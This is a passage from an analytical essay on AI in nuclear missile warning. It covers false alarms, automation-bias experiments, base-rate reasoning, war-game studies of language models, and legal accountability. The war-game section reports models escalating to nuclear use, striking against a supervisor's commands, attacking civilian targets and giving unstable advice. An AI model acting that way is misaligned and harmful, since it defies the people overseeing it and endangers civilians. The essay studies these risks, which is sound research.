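All these warnings were false, so an officer who disbelieved every warning would have been right every time. The cases therefore cannot show how well anyone could tell a false warning from a true one.

American officers had practice at dismissing alarms. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day. Duty officers held another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to the next level of conference, which brought in more senior people, and none led to the last, which would have included the president.

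The two senators concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had corrected the machine's mistake, so in their view the system as a whole had worked. But they noticed confusion among the crews even after everyone agreed the data were false, and they asked whether those crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

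The sample includes only averted disasters, and timing may have helped a good deal in some of them. The National Security Archive summarises political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was a real possibility in 1980. On 15 March, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to threaten an unusual area. The faulty computer produced its long alarm less than twelve weeks later. If the two had happened together, the sensors would have detected real missiles while the screens falsely showed hundreds.

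The record supports the narrower conclusion that people can reject a convincing display if they have a separate source of information they trust and a few minutes to consult it.

### Patriot and Vincennes

Crews of conventional weapons have made fatal mistakes both by trusting machines too much and by trusting them too little. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate accidents, killing three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame the accidents partly on the automated systems that track aircraft and tell friend from enemy. Human and machine failures compounded each other. The operators trusted the system too much, as their organisation had taught them to do, and it was standard practice to leave the equipment on its automated settings.

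In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The crew may instead have misread the system, since its data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

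A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would not have helped the passengers in 1988.

### Experiments with aircraft pictures

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The estimated chance of changing an answer after an AI suggestion was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most.

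Horowitz and Kahn attribute this curve to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers made the suggestions right or wrong at random, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 of 9,016 people answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

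Kahn and colleagues then gave the same test to future army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022, who had attended university and were no older than 25.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten aircraft and had ten or seven seconds to identify each one as friend or enemy from the shape of its tail, the shape of its wing tips and the taper of its wings. In the five harder rounds, one of these features was completely hidden. In most rounds, the person gave a first answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The adviser was labelled either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

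| Result | 702 civilians | 236 cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice (discussion of results) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Automation bias: followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Automation bias, counting only easier rounds with wrong AI advice, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion: did not follow right AI advice in the easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

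Kahn and colleagues give two sets of switching rates without explaining why one is about half the other. In both, the cadets changed their answers much less often than the civilians did.

In the lower set, cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was labelled well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was labelled as still in testing. For civilians, the label made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence for a system. The cadets did pay attention to that evidence, but it could not make them more accurate here, because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

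The clearest result is that cadets showed less automation bias than civilians. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but they say they cannot prove it. They also found that a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the AI part of this explanation. In addition, the cadets all attended one American academy and took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had made AI's mistakes much more familiar.

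The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, which is barely better than chance. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so some of what the study counts as bias may have been sensible.

The figures for algorithm aversion look worse but are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that whatever keeps cadets from trusting AI too much does not prevent this undertrust. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals are too high for that. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519 rounds. They counted 516, but if the advice was right half the time,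 it would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those rounds.

The 44 per cent therefore seems to include cadets who had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. The true rate of aversion could be much lower. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers.

### From aircraft to missile warning

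The experiment resembles missile warning in some respects. People had seconds to identify a possible threat, the machine could be wrong, and they could compare its advice with their own evidence. The experiment gives some reason to expect that officers with the right training would follow bad advice less readily than the general public.

Unlike the cadets, warning crews work with the same system for long periods, which could make them better at spotting its faults or less likely to keep looking for them. The cadets also earned their credit for finishing the survey whatever they answered, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Real danger might make an officer more careful, or it might lead to the kind of mistake the *Vincennes* crew made.

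The cadets had a guide to the features that marked an enemy aircraft. Nobody has ever seen a large nuclear attack, so no such guide exists for one, and Petrov had to guess what it would look like.

They also gave their own answer before receiving any advice. An officer facing a warning display would often see the computer's assessment first and then have to find a reason to doubt it, which is probably harder than sticking to an answer already given.

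Each cadet answered alone, without a chain of command. In June 1980, officers at several command posts could compare their screens, which helped them recognise the error. But a chain of command can make the problem worse if a junior officer is reluctant to question a system that a commander relies on. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation's procedures could require people to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, training individuals to avoid bias would not help much.

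Finally, the experiment tested whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they would miss a threat because the machine had raised no alarm. In missile warning, this could happen if software discarded the track of a real missile as false.

### Remedies, and the problem with accurate software

Giving a person the final say does not prevent automation bias. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, cites research in which people relied too heavily on algorithms even though they kept the formal authority to decide.

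Independent checking has the best support. Romeo and Conti, in a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people question a program's output and verify it for themselves. The repairs of 1980 added a similar check. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After June, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who judge whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it.

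NORAD also changed its displays and messages. It gave its staff a screen showing what their computers were sending to the other command posts, which they had never been able to see. It stopped using the same format for routine test messages and attack warnings, so a stray digit could no longer turn one into the other. Blair later wrote that the warning system continued to fail after 1980 but that the failures did not trigger alerts. This is encouraging, though it does not show which of the changes made the difference.

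Some newer displays try to make people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own judgement first. That takes time, which a warning crew may not have. Romeo and Conti found that overly simple or very demanding explanations may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A confidence score with a one-line reason might therefore reassure an officer without helping them spot a mistake.

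The evidence for training is weaker. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but the researchers did not compare trained cadets with similar cadets who had missed the training. It is also unclear whether any benefit would come from the lessons on AI, the practice at making decisions under pressure, or greater skill at the task.

More accurate software can make all this harder. Lyell and Coiera, in another review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied, probably because checking a good system almost never seems worthwhile. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an officer who checks every case will usually go through hundreds in a row without finding an error, and may have stopped checking by the time one occurs.

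The crews of 1979 and 1980 had practice judging warnings because they dealt with doubtful readings every day. Software that filtered out most of those readings would save crews work but give them less practice. The false alarms that remained would tend to be the ones that looked most like real attacks.

AI could also remove the comparison that showed the 1979 attack warning was false. If one system merged the satellite, radar and intelligence data and sent the same picture to every command post, officers would have no second picture to compare it with. Designers could prevent this by keeping a direct line from the sensors to the people who assess a warning. Commanders would then have to set aside some of the minutes the software saved so that those people had time to check the sensor data.

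## How far a machine's assessment of a nuclear threat can be trusted

A warning system can pass almost every test and still raise mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Base-rate bias is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and ignoring how rare the event is. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) describes this problem in the search for signals from extraterrestrials. If only ten in every million radio signals were artificial, a program that looked for them would need to be extremely accurate before its detections were credible.

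### What one alarm means

The figures in this example and the ones that build on it are invented. Suppose a system judges once a day whether an attack is under way, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, or about one attack in 2,700 years. This starting probability is called the prior. The system raises the alarm for 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once in 27 years.

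Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real. It divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm, true or false:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

Only about 1 per cent of the system's alarms would be real. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

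Such an alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated probability of an attack nearly 10,000-fold. That is a good reason to wake an officer and check another sensor, but not to launch anything. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a study that revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, presents a model that first estimates the probability of a crisis and then decides whether to issue an alert, weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed attack. By the same logic, the probability needed to wake an officer should be far lower than the probability needed for any irreversible step.

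### A second sensor, and one that repeats the first

Adding a second sensor with the same error rates makes warnings far more reliable if the two sensors' errors are independent. The second sensor would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks, but it would also give a false alarm on only about one of the 10,000 days when the first did. When both raised the alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 99 per cent. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology.

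If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the two would agree on a false alarm 5,000 times, and a double alarm would have about a 2 per cent chance of being real.

| Invented case | True alarms in 100 million days | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors; the second repeats one in 100 of the first's false alarms | 98 | 100 | Just under 50% |
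| Two sensors; the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | About 2% |
| One sensor in a crisis, with a prior of one in 1,000 | 99,000 | 9,990 | About 91% |

Software that merges sensor data can stop satellite and radar warnings from being independent, even though the two sensors work on different physical principles. Suppose the program accepts weaker radar tracks once a satellite has reported a launch. It will detect more real missiles, but it will also report more missiles that don't exist when the satellite is wrong. The display would still show that two sensors agree. An officer might take this to mean a 99 per cent chance of attack when the true figure was closer to 2 per cent.

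A buyer would also need to know how often the satellite and radar channels fail together after the software has processed them, because separate accuracy figures for each would not reveal this. Engineers can estimate part of that rate from recorded false alarms, but the records will not include faults that have not yet occurred.

### Who sets the prior

In the last row of the table, the sensor is as accurate as before, but a single alarm now means a 91 per cent chance of attack. If a crisis makes an attack a thousand times more likely, officers are right to take the alarm much more seriously. But nobody can measure that increase. If officials assume a prior of one in 1,000 while the true figure is still one in a million, they will think an attack is 91 per cent likely when the actual chance is 1 per cent.

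A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because countries hold more exercises, test more missiles and try to jam each other's sensors. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the 91 per cent would fall to about 50.

In the Cold War cases, officers supplied the prior, for instance by asking why the Soviet Union would attack while its leader was in New York. Software can have a prior that nobody consciously chose. If developers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days, it will learn to treat the two as equally likely. With the same sensor as in the example, it would report a 99.99 per cent chance of attack for an alarm that in peacetime indicates a 1 per cent chance.

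Engineers know how to correct for this, but they need a realistic prior, and choosing one means judging an adversary's intentions. A contractor should not make that judgement by default. The software could report only how strongly the readings favour an attack, while officials choose the prior and state it openly. According to *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, CIA methodologists saw a similar advantage in Bayesian methods, which let analysts assess each signal separately and then update their earlier belief. Officials would have to agree on the prior, and on what could change it, before a crisis, because a president with seven minutes to decide is unlikely to choose a realistic prior.

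### What the software has never seen

The example also assumes that someone knows the error rates. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 days, a tester needs about 30,000 independent days without one, or more than 80 years. Recorded sensor data can speed this up, because quiet days and missile tests are plentiful. The detection rate is harder to establish because, with no real attack to learn from, a claim of 99 per cent detection could only come from simulations.

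Nuclear warning software that learned from realistic simulation tapes would learn to classify them as attacks. If such a tape were fed into the live system by mistake, as happened in 1979, the software might recognise it better than any other input.

A real attack could also look unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a program has learned from Russian tests in which one or two missiles of a known type leave a known site. The attack might involve a new missile, launched in large numbers from an unexpected area after earlier strikes had blinded some of the satellites. The program would still have to produce a score, and it could match the attack to the wrong familiar pattern with high confidence. Lin thinks that AI is no better than people at dealing with "unknown unknowns", and that people can at least sometimes guess what lies beyond the data. Language models can guess too, but nobody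 can predict how often their guesses will be right.

An enemy may deliberately mislead a machine that assesses nuclear threats. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and even social media posts. According to Palantir, it can also notify users automatically when the data meet conditions they have set. The article does not mention nuclear use, but if a similar tool watched for preparations for a nuclear strike, an intelligence agency could forge posts about missile trucks leaving their base and fake the signals of naval vessels putting to sea. The software might count these as separate pieces of evidence even though one agency had made them all. An attacker could also make real missiles resemble the tracks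 that the software discards.

Finally, a program may give no usable reason for its output. Lin argues that machine learning is basically statistics, so by itself it can find correlations but cannot explain causes. If every simulated attack in the training data came with heavy military radio traffic, the program might report an attack during a large exercise mainly because of the radio traffic. An officer who saw only the score would not know that this was a reason to discount the warning.

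Physical instruments are easier to check than AI systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors used a device that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Other experts could check those readings against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method that would reveal an AI system's harmful errors before they happen. Research into the inner workings of these systems has not yet produced evidence that experts in the field would generally accept.

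### Language models in simulated crises

Wood and colleagues warn that objections to one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. The false-alarm rate of a program that sorts radar tracks does not measure how well a language model drafts options for a president. To learn how language models might behave as advisers, researchers have placed them in simulated crises and recorded their choices.

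*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one model at a time controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each of five models ran ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21 per cent of its actions, or about once per run, and GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, used them in about 7 per cent, or roughly 20 times per run.

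These models are now obsolete. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands.

The most detailed nuclear simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side carried out tactical nuclear strikes, meaning limited strikes in the disputed area. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland.

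| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced itself, so the last column represents only three cases. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, but the game's accident rule escalated its action to all-out war. This rule gave every nuclear action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the player intended. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

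Time pressure seemed to affect GPT-5.2's decisions a great deal. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. The result is still relevant to missile warning, where there is always a deadline, because a model that seemed restrained in an unhurried test might behave differently in a real alert.

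The 95 per cent figure partly reflects the game's rules. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won outright. Conceding gained a player nothing, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. The instructions also described one of the leaders as a risk-taker. Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by arguing that they behaved very differently under identical conditions. For the same reason, the differences between models are better evidence about the models than the overall rate of nuclear use is, though 21 games are too few to measure those differences precisely.

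*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of winning by asking separate multiple-choice questions. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that sells language-model tools to the military. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model.

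These rates look much lower than Payne's partly because he counted a game as nuclear if either side used a weapon at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted each answer separately.

The researchers' more troubling result concerns consistency. When they asked a model each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, it gave the same answer every time for just 43 per cent of the questions. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. An operator could reduce that randomness, which would make the advice more consistent but not necessarily better.

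Small changes in the instructions can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. In one version, where the country was certain to win without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose to launch in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English, but never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. When that instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the figure was 37 per cent.

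Five of the nine models launched in most runs, whatever the language. Touchent designed the exercise as a board game in which launching always won, with no retaliation or mention of victims, so the high launch rates are not surprising. But the jump from 40 to 93 per cent is hard to excuse, because the added instruction only told the model to reason in the language of the prompt.

### Are the models more aggressive than people?

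None of these studies had human players. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. They suggest, without testing it, that the models may have learned from a scholarly literature that pays more attention to escalation than to de-escalation. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his study remarkably high by historical standards, but he is comparing models in a game with leaders making real decisions.

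Lamparth and colleagues directly compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. But the game had no nuclear options. The introduction to the ChinaTalk interview calls AI systems in war games "more trigger-happy than humans". That is a reasonable suspicion about nuclear use, but these experiments don't establish it.

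The targets a model chooses can also be checked against the laws of war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, did this in 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models broke the rule against attacking civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for the civilian harm the models would accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. If a similar drift occurred in nuclear planning, a model could draft more destructive options late in a crisis than at the start, even if its instructions had not changed.

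### What the games do not show

All these researchers tested general-purpose models, while a military would probably adapt a model to its own work. Drinkall lists several such American projects, including Defense Llama, which Scale AI built from a Meta model to propose courses of action, and Thunderforge, a prototype that drafts plans for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Drinkall does not claim to predict how such systems behave. Training for military use might make a model more careful, or it might remove some of the restraint that its original developers added.

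The games also gave the models an unrealistic amount of influence. In several, a model played the leader and its choice took effect at once. Planners and lawyers would review a real adviser's draft, at least when there was time, and could reject a bad option. How often they did would depend on how well people resist a machine's advice, which the games did not examine.

The way researchers put the question also affects how models respond. Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. Refusing might be the right response from a chatbot, but it would be a serious fault in a planning tool that officers depended on. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but neither approach can show how a model would respond to a real alert.

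No model in these games had to decide whether an attack was real, which is their most important limitation as evidence about warning. The researchers supplied the facts of the crisis and the model chose a response, so the results don't measure how often software would mistake a harmless object for a missile. They do show that a model can reason fluently about strategy and still make unstable choices. A government that wanted to use such a model would therefore need evidence that the model's choices were stable in the job it would be given.

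### How AI could improve warning

The case for AI is stronger in detection than in advice. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that AI might detect an attack sooner and combine reports faster and perhaps more accurately than people do, which would give a president more time to decide. Lin accepts that AI could help resolve conflicting signals more quickly, but warns that it could also produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances.

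If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from one in 10,000 to one in a million and still detected 99 per cent of attacks, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. Developers have real data for reducing false alarms, because sensors constantly record satellites, falling rocket bodies, the moon and missile tests. A program can learn from these records what is not an attack, but they cannot be used to check whether it has also learned to dismiss a real attack.

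Even this hundredfold improvement would help less than a second independent sensor, which raised the figure to 99 per cent. Designers could try to get both benefits by adapting Depp and Scharre's "dual algorithm" rule, with one program for the satellites and another for the radars. Each program would report its finding before receiving anything from the other. The data could be merged after officers knew whether the two programs agreed.

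A new program would also have to improve on today's warning system, not the one used in 1979. Vaddi thinks decades of work on safety and reliability have made the false alarms of the Cold War much less likely, and that AI may bring new kinds of failure. The better the existing system is, the less AI can add and the longer it would take to prove any improvement.

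## Who answers for a wrong assessment in nuclear command

After a false nuclear warning, an inquiry can ask whether each person involved deserves blame and whether anyone can make them explain themselves. The two answers often differ for the same person. A president may be partly to blame for an alert but never have to justify it in court. A duty officer may lose their career over a software error that other people introduced.

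### An invented false alarm

Suppose an American contractor supplies the kind of merging software described earlier, which accepts weaker radar tracks once a satellite has reported a launch. Its developers disclose this rule in the technical manual. The Pentagon's test team measures the false-alarm rates of the satellite and radar channels separately, but runs out of time to measure how often both fail together, and says so in its report. A general who wants the program in service by the end of the year reads the report and accepts it anyway.

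Six months later, a satellite registers sunlight on clouds over the Pacific as missiles rising from a submarine. The program rates the warning as low confidence. It then picks up faint radar echoes from a disintegrating rocket body, which it would normally discard, and raises its rating to high. The duty officer has two minutes, no direct view of the radar data, and a screen showing that two sensors agree. She passes the warning on with high confidence.

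The commander of the nuclear forces repeats to the president that two sensors agree and recommends an alert. The president approves it. Bomber crews start their engines, and a mechanic suffers serious burns in the rush. Nine minutes after the first signal, a radar crew looking at its own screens reports that there are no missiles. The president cancels the alert before anyone launches a weapon.

| Who | What they could know | What they could have changed | Who could call them to account | Possible sanction |
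|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A satellite error would make the program less strict about radar data | The rule on weak tracks; a warning on the officer's screen | The Pentagon, under the contract; a court, if a lawsuit survived | Lost payment or future work; damages |
| Tester | Nobody had measured joint failures | Could have asked for more time or advised against acceptance | Superiors; an inspector general | Reprimand; lost promotion |
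| Accepting commander | The same, from the test report | Could have delayed the program or given the duty desk a direct radar feed | Superiors; a military court; Congress | Loss of command; punishment for neglect of duty |
| Duty officer | A high rating and an apparent agreement between sensors | Could have reported lower confidence | Superiors; a military court | Removal from duty; punishment for neglect |
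| Adviser | The officer's report, and perhaps the program's known limits | Could have advised waiting for the radar crew | The president; the defence secretary; Congress | Dismissal |
| Head of state | What the adviser said in about a minute | Could have waited; could have set rules for such software years earlier | Congress; voters | Removal from office; electoral defeat |
| The state | Everything above, scattered among its offices | The whole arrangement | Other states; an international court, with consent | Compensation; an apology |

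On these facts, the general deserves the largest share of the blame. He knew that nobody had measured joint failures, had months to order the test, and could have kept the program out of service. The people on duty that night had minutes to act and almost none of the relevant knowledge.

Small changes to the story would shift the blame. Most of it would fall on the testers if they had left the omission out of their report, or on the contractor if it had concealed the rule about weak tracks. The officer would deserve more of it if she had ignored a radar display beside her. The adviser's share depends on whether anyone had told him about the test report. If he knew that the sensors might not be independent and still presented their agreement as confirmation, he misled the president.

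Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, want militaries to settle such duties in advance, for design, deployment and operation. They also propose a test of control for decision-support systems, which requires the people who decide to be able to judge whether the machine's reading is true, weigh its advice, estimate the consequences of acting on it, and filter out what they do not trust. The duty officer was in the loop, but she fails this test because she had no way to judge the reading. A military that adopted the test would have to give her the radar data or stop treating her approval as a check.

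### What the state owes

Other states can hold the United States responsible without working out these shares of blame. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's rank and even if it exceeded its authority. The duty officer, the general and the president are all organs of the United States. The contractor's engineers normally are not, but American officers acted on the program's output, so the government could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software or its maker.

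The state is responsible only if it has also broken an obligation. The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, but a nine-minute alert at home is probably not a threat in that sense. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. If Washington told Moscow nothing, Russia could claim a breach even though nobody had fired.

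If the president had launched, the United States would have claimed self-defence. Lawyers call it "putative" self-defence when a state honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Amoroso and colleagues say that lawyers have explored this little, and mostly for cyberattacks. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective", which counts against excusing an honest mistake. A more lenient rule might excuse reasonable mistakes. Under that rule, the general's decision would matter again, because a government that knew about the missing test would have trouble calling its reliance on the program reasonable.

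Even a true warning would not make every response lawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it left open whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The judges were evenly split, so the court's president cast the deciding vote.

A state responsible for a wrongful act owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. This is hard to enforce because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States in that court over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Such a settlement compensates victims but does not establish who in the decision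 chain made the mistake.

### Why criminal law hardly reaches a false warning

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, knew or in the circumstances should have known about it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. The knowledge requirement is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

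The hypothetical case contains no war crime by a subordinate, because a mistaken alert is not a war crime and software is not a subordinate that can commit one. If the president had ordered an attack on a city's population, that could have been a war crime whether the warning was true or false, because the ban on attacking civilians applies even to a state that is defending itself. The general who accepted a poorly tested program would be guilty only if he knew, or should have known, that such a crime was coming.

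The court would have trouble hearing the case anyway. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Britain and France have, but France declared on joining that the statute's article on war crimes covers only conventional weapons.

Criminal law applies more readily when commanders use a tool repeatedly and know its error rate. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press investigations, based largely on anonymous Israeli sources, into programs that helped choose bombing targets in Gaza. The sources put the programs' error rate at about 10 per cent and described officers who spent around 20 seconds approving a target. Amoroso and colleagues argue that, if the reports are accurate, those involved accepted that they were virtually certain to strike people they were not allowed to attack, which could make individuals guilty of war crimes. Missile-warning software would rarely raise a serious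 false alarm, and in the invented case nobody had measured how often it would. The general therefore took a risk of unknown size, which is harder to treat as knowledge.

American military courts can convict service members who neglect a duty that they knew about or reasonably should have known about. This law would be easier to apply to the officer than to the general, even though it seems to suit his case. A duty desk runs on written checklists, so a prosecutor can point to the step she missed. Accepting new equipment is a matter of discretion, so unless a rule required the general to obtain a figure for joint failures, he could argue that he had merely made a difficult judgement.

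### Reviews of weapons, and software that is not a weapon

Such a rule could come from the law on weapon reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Britain and France have joined, but maintain that the Protocol's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons.

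It is doubtful whether a warning program counts as a weapon. A lawyer could argue that software that shapes the decision to fire is part of a method of warfare, but current American practice for counter-drone equipment suggests otherwise. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Under the memo, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not cover nuclear warning, but if the same approach were applied there, the general in the invented case would have had to justify a refusal in writing, while the program might have received interim approval despite the missing test.

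The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department wrote it partly to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in such weapons. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. Weapons must also go through rigorous verification and realistic operational testing. Commanders and operators must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to the department's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

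Realistic testing would probably have exposed the fault in the invented program. But the directive's testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and this program neither selects nor attacks a target. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, the directive also applies mainly to the government and not to private companies. Even for weapons, Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials could waive parts of the directive and that it did not cover the CIA, and called for more transparent reviews.

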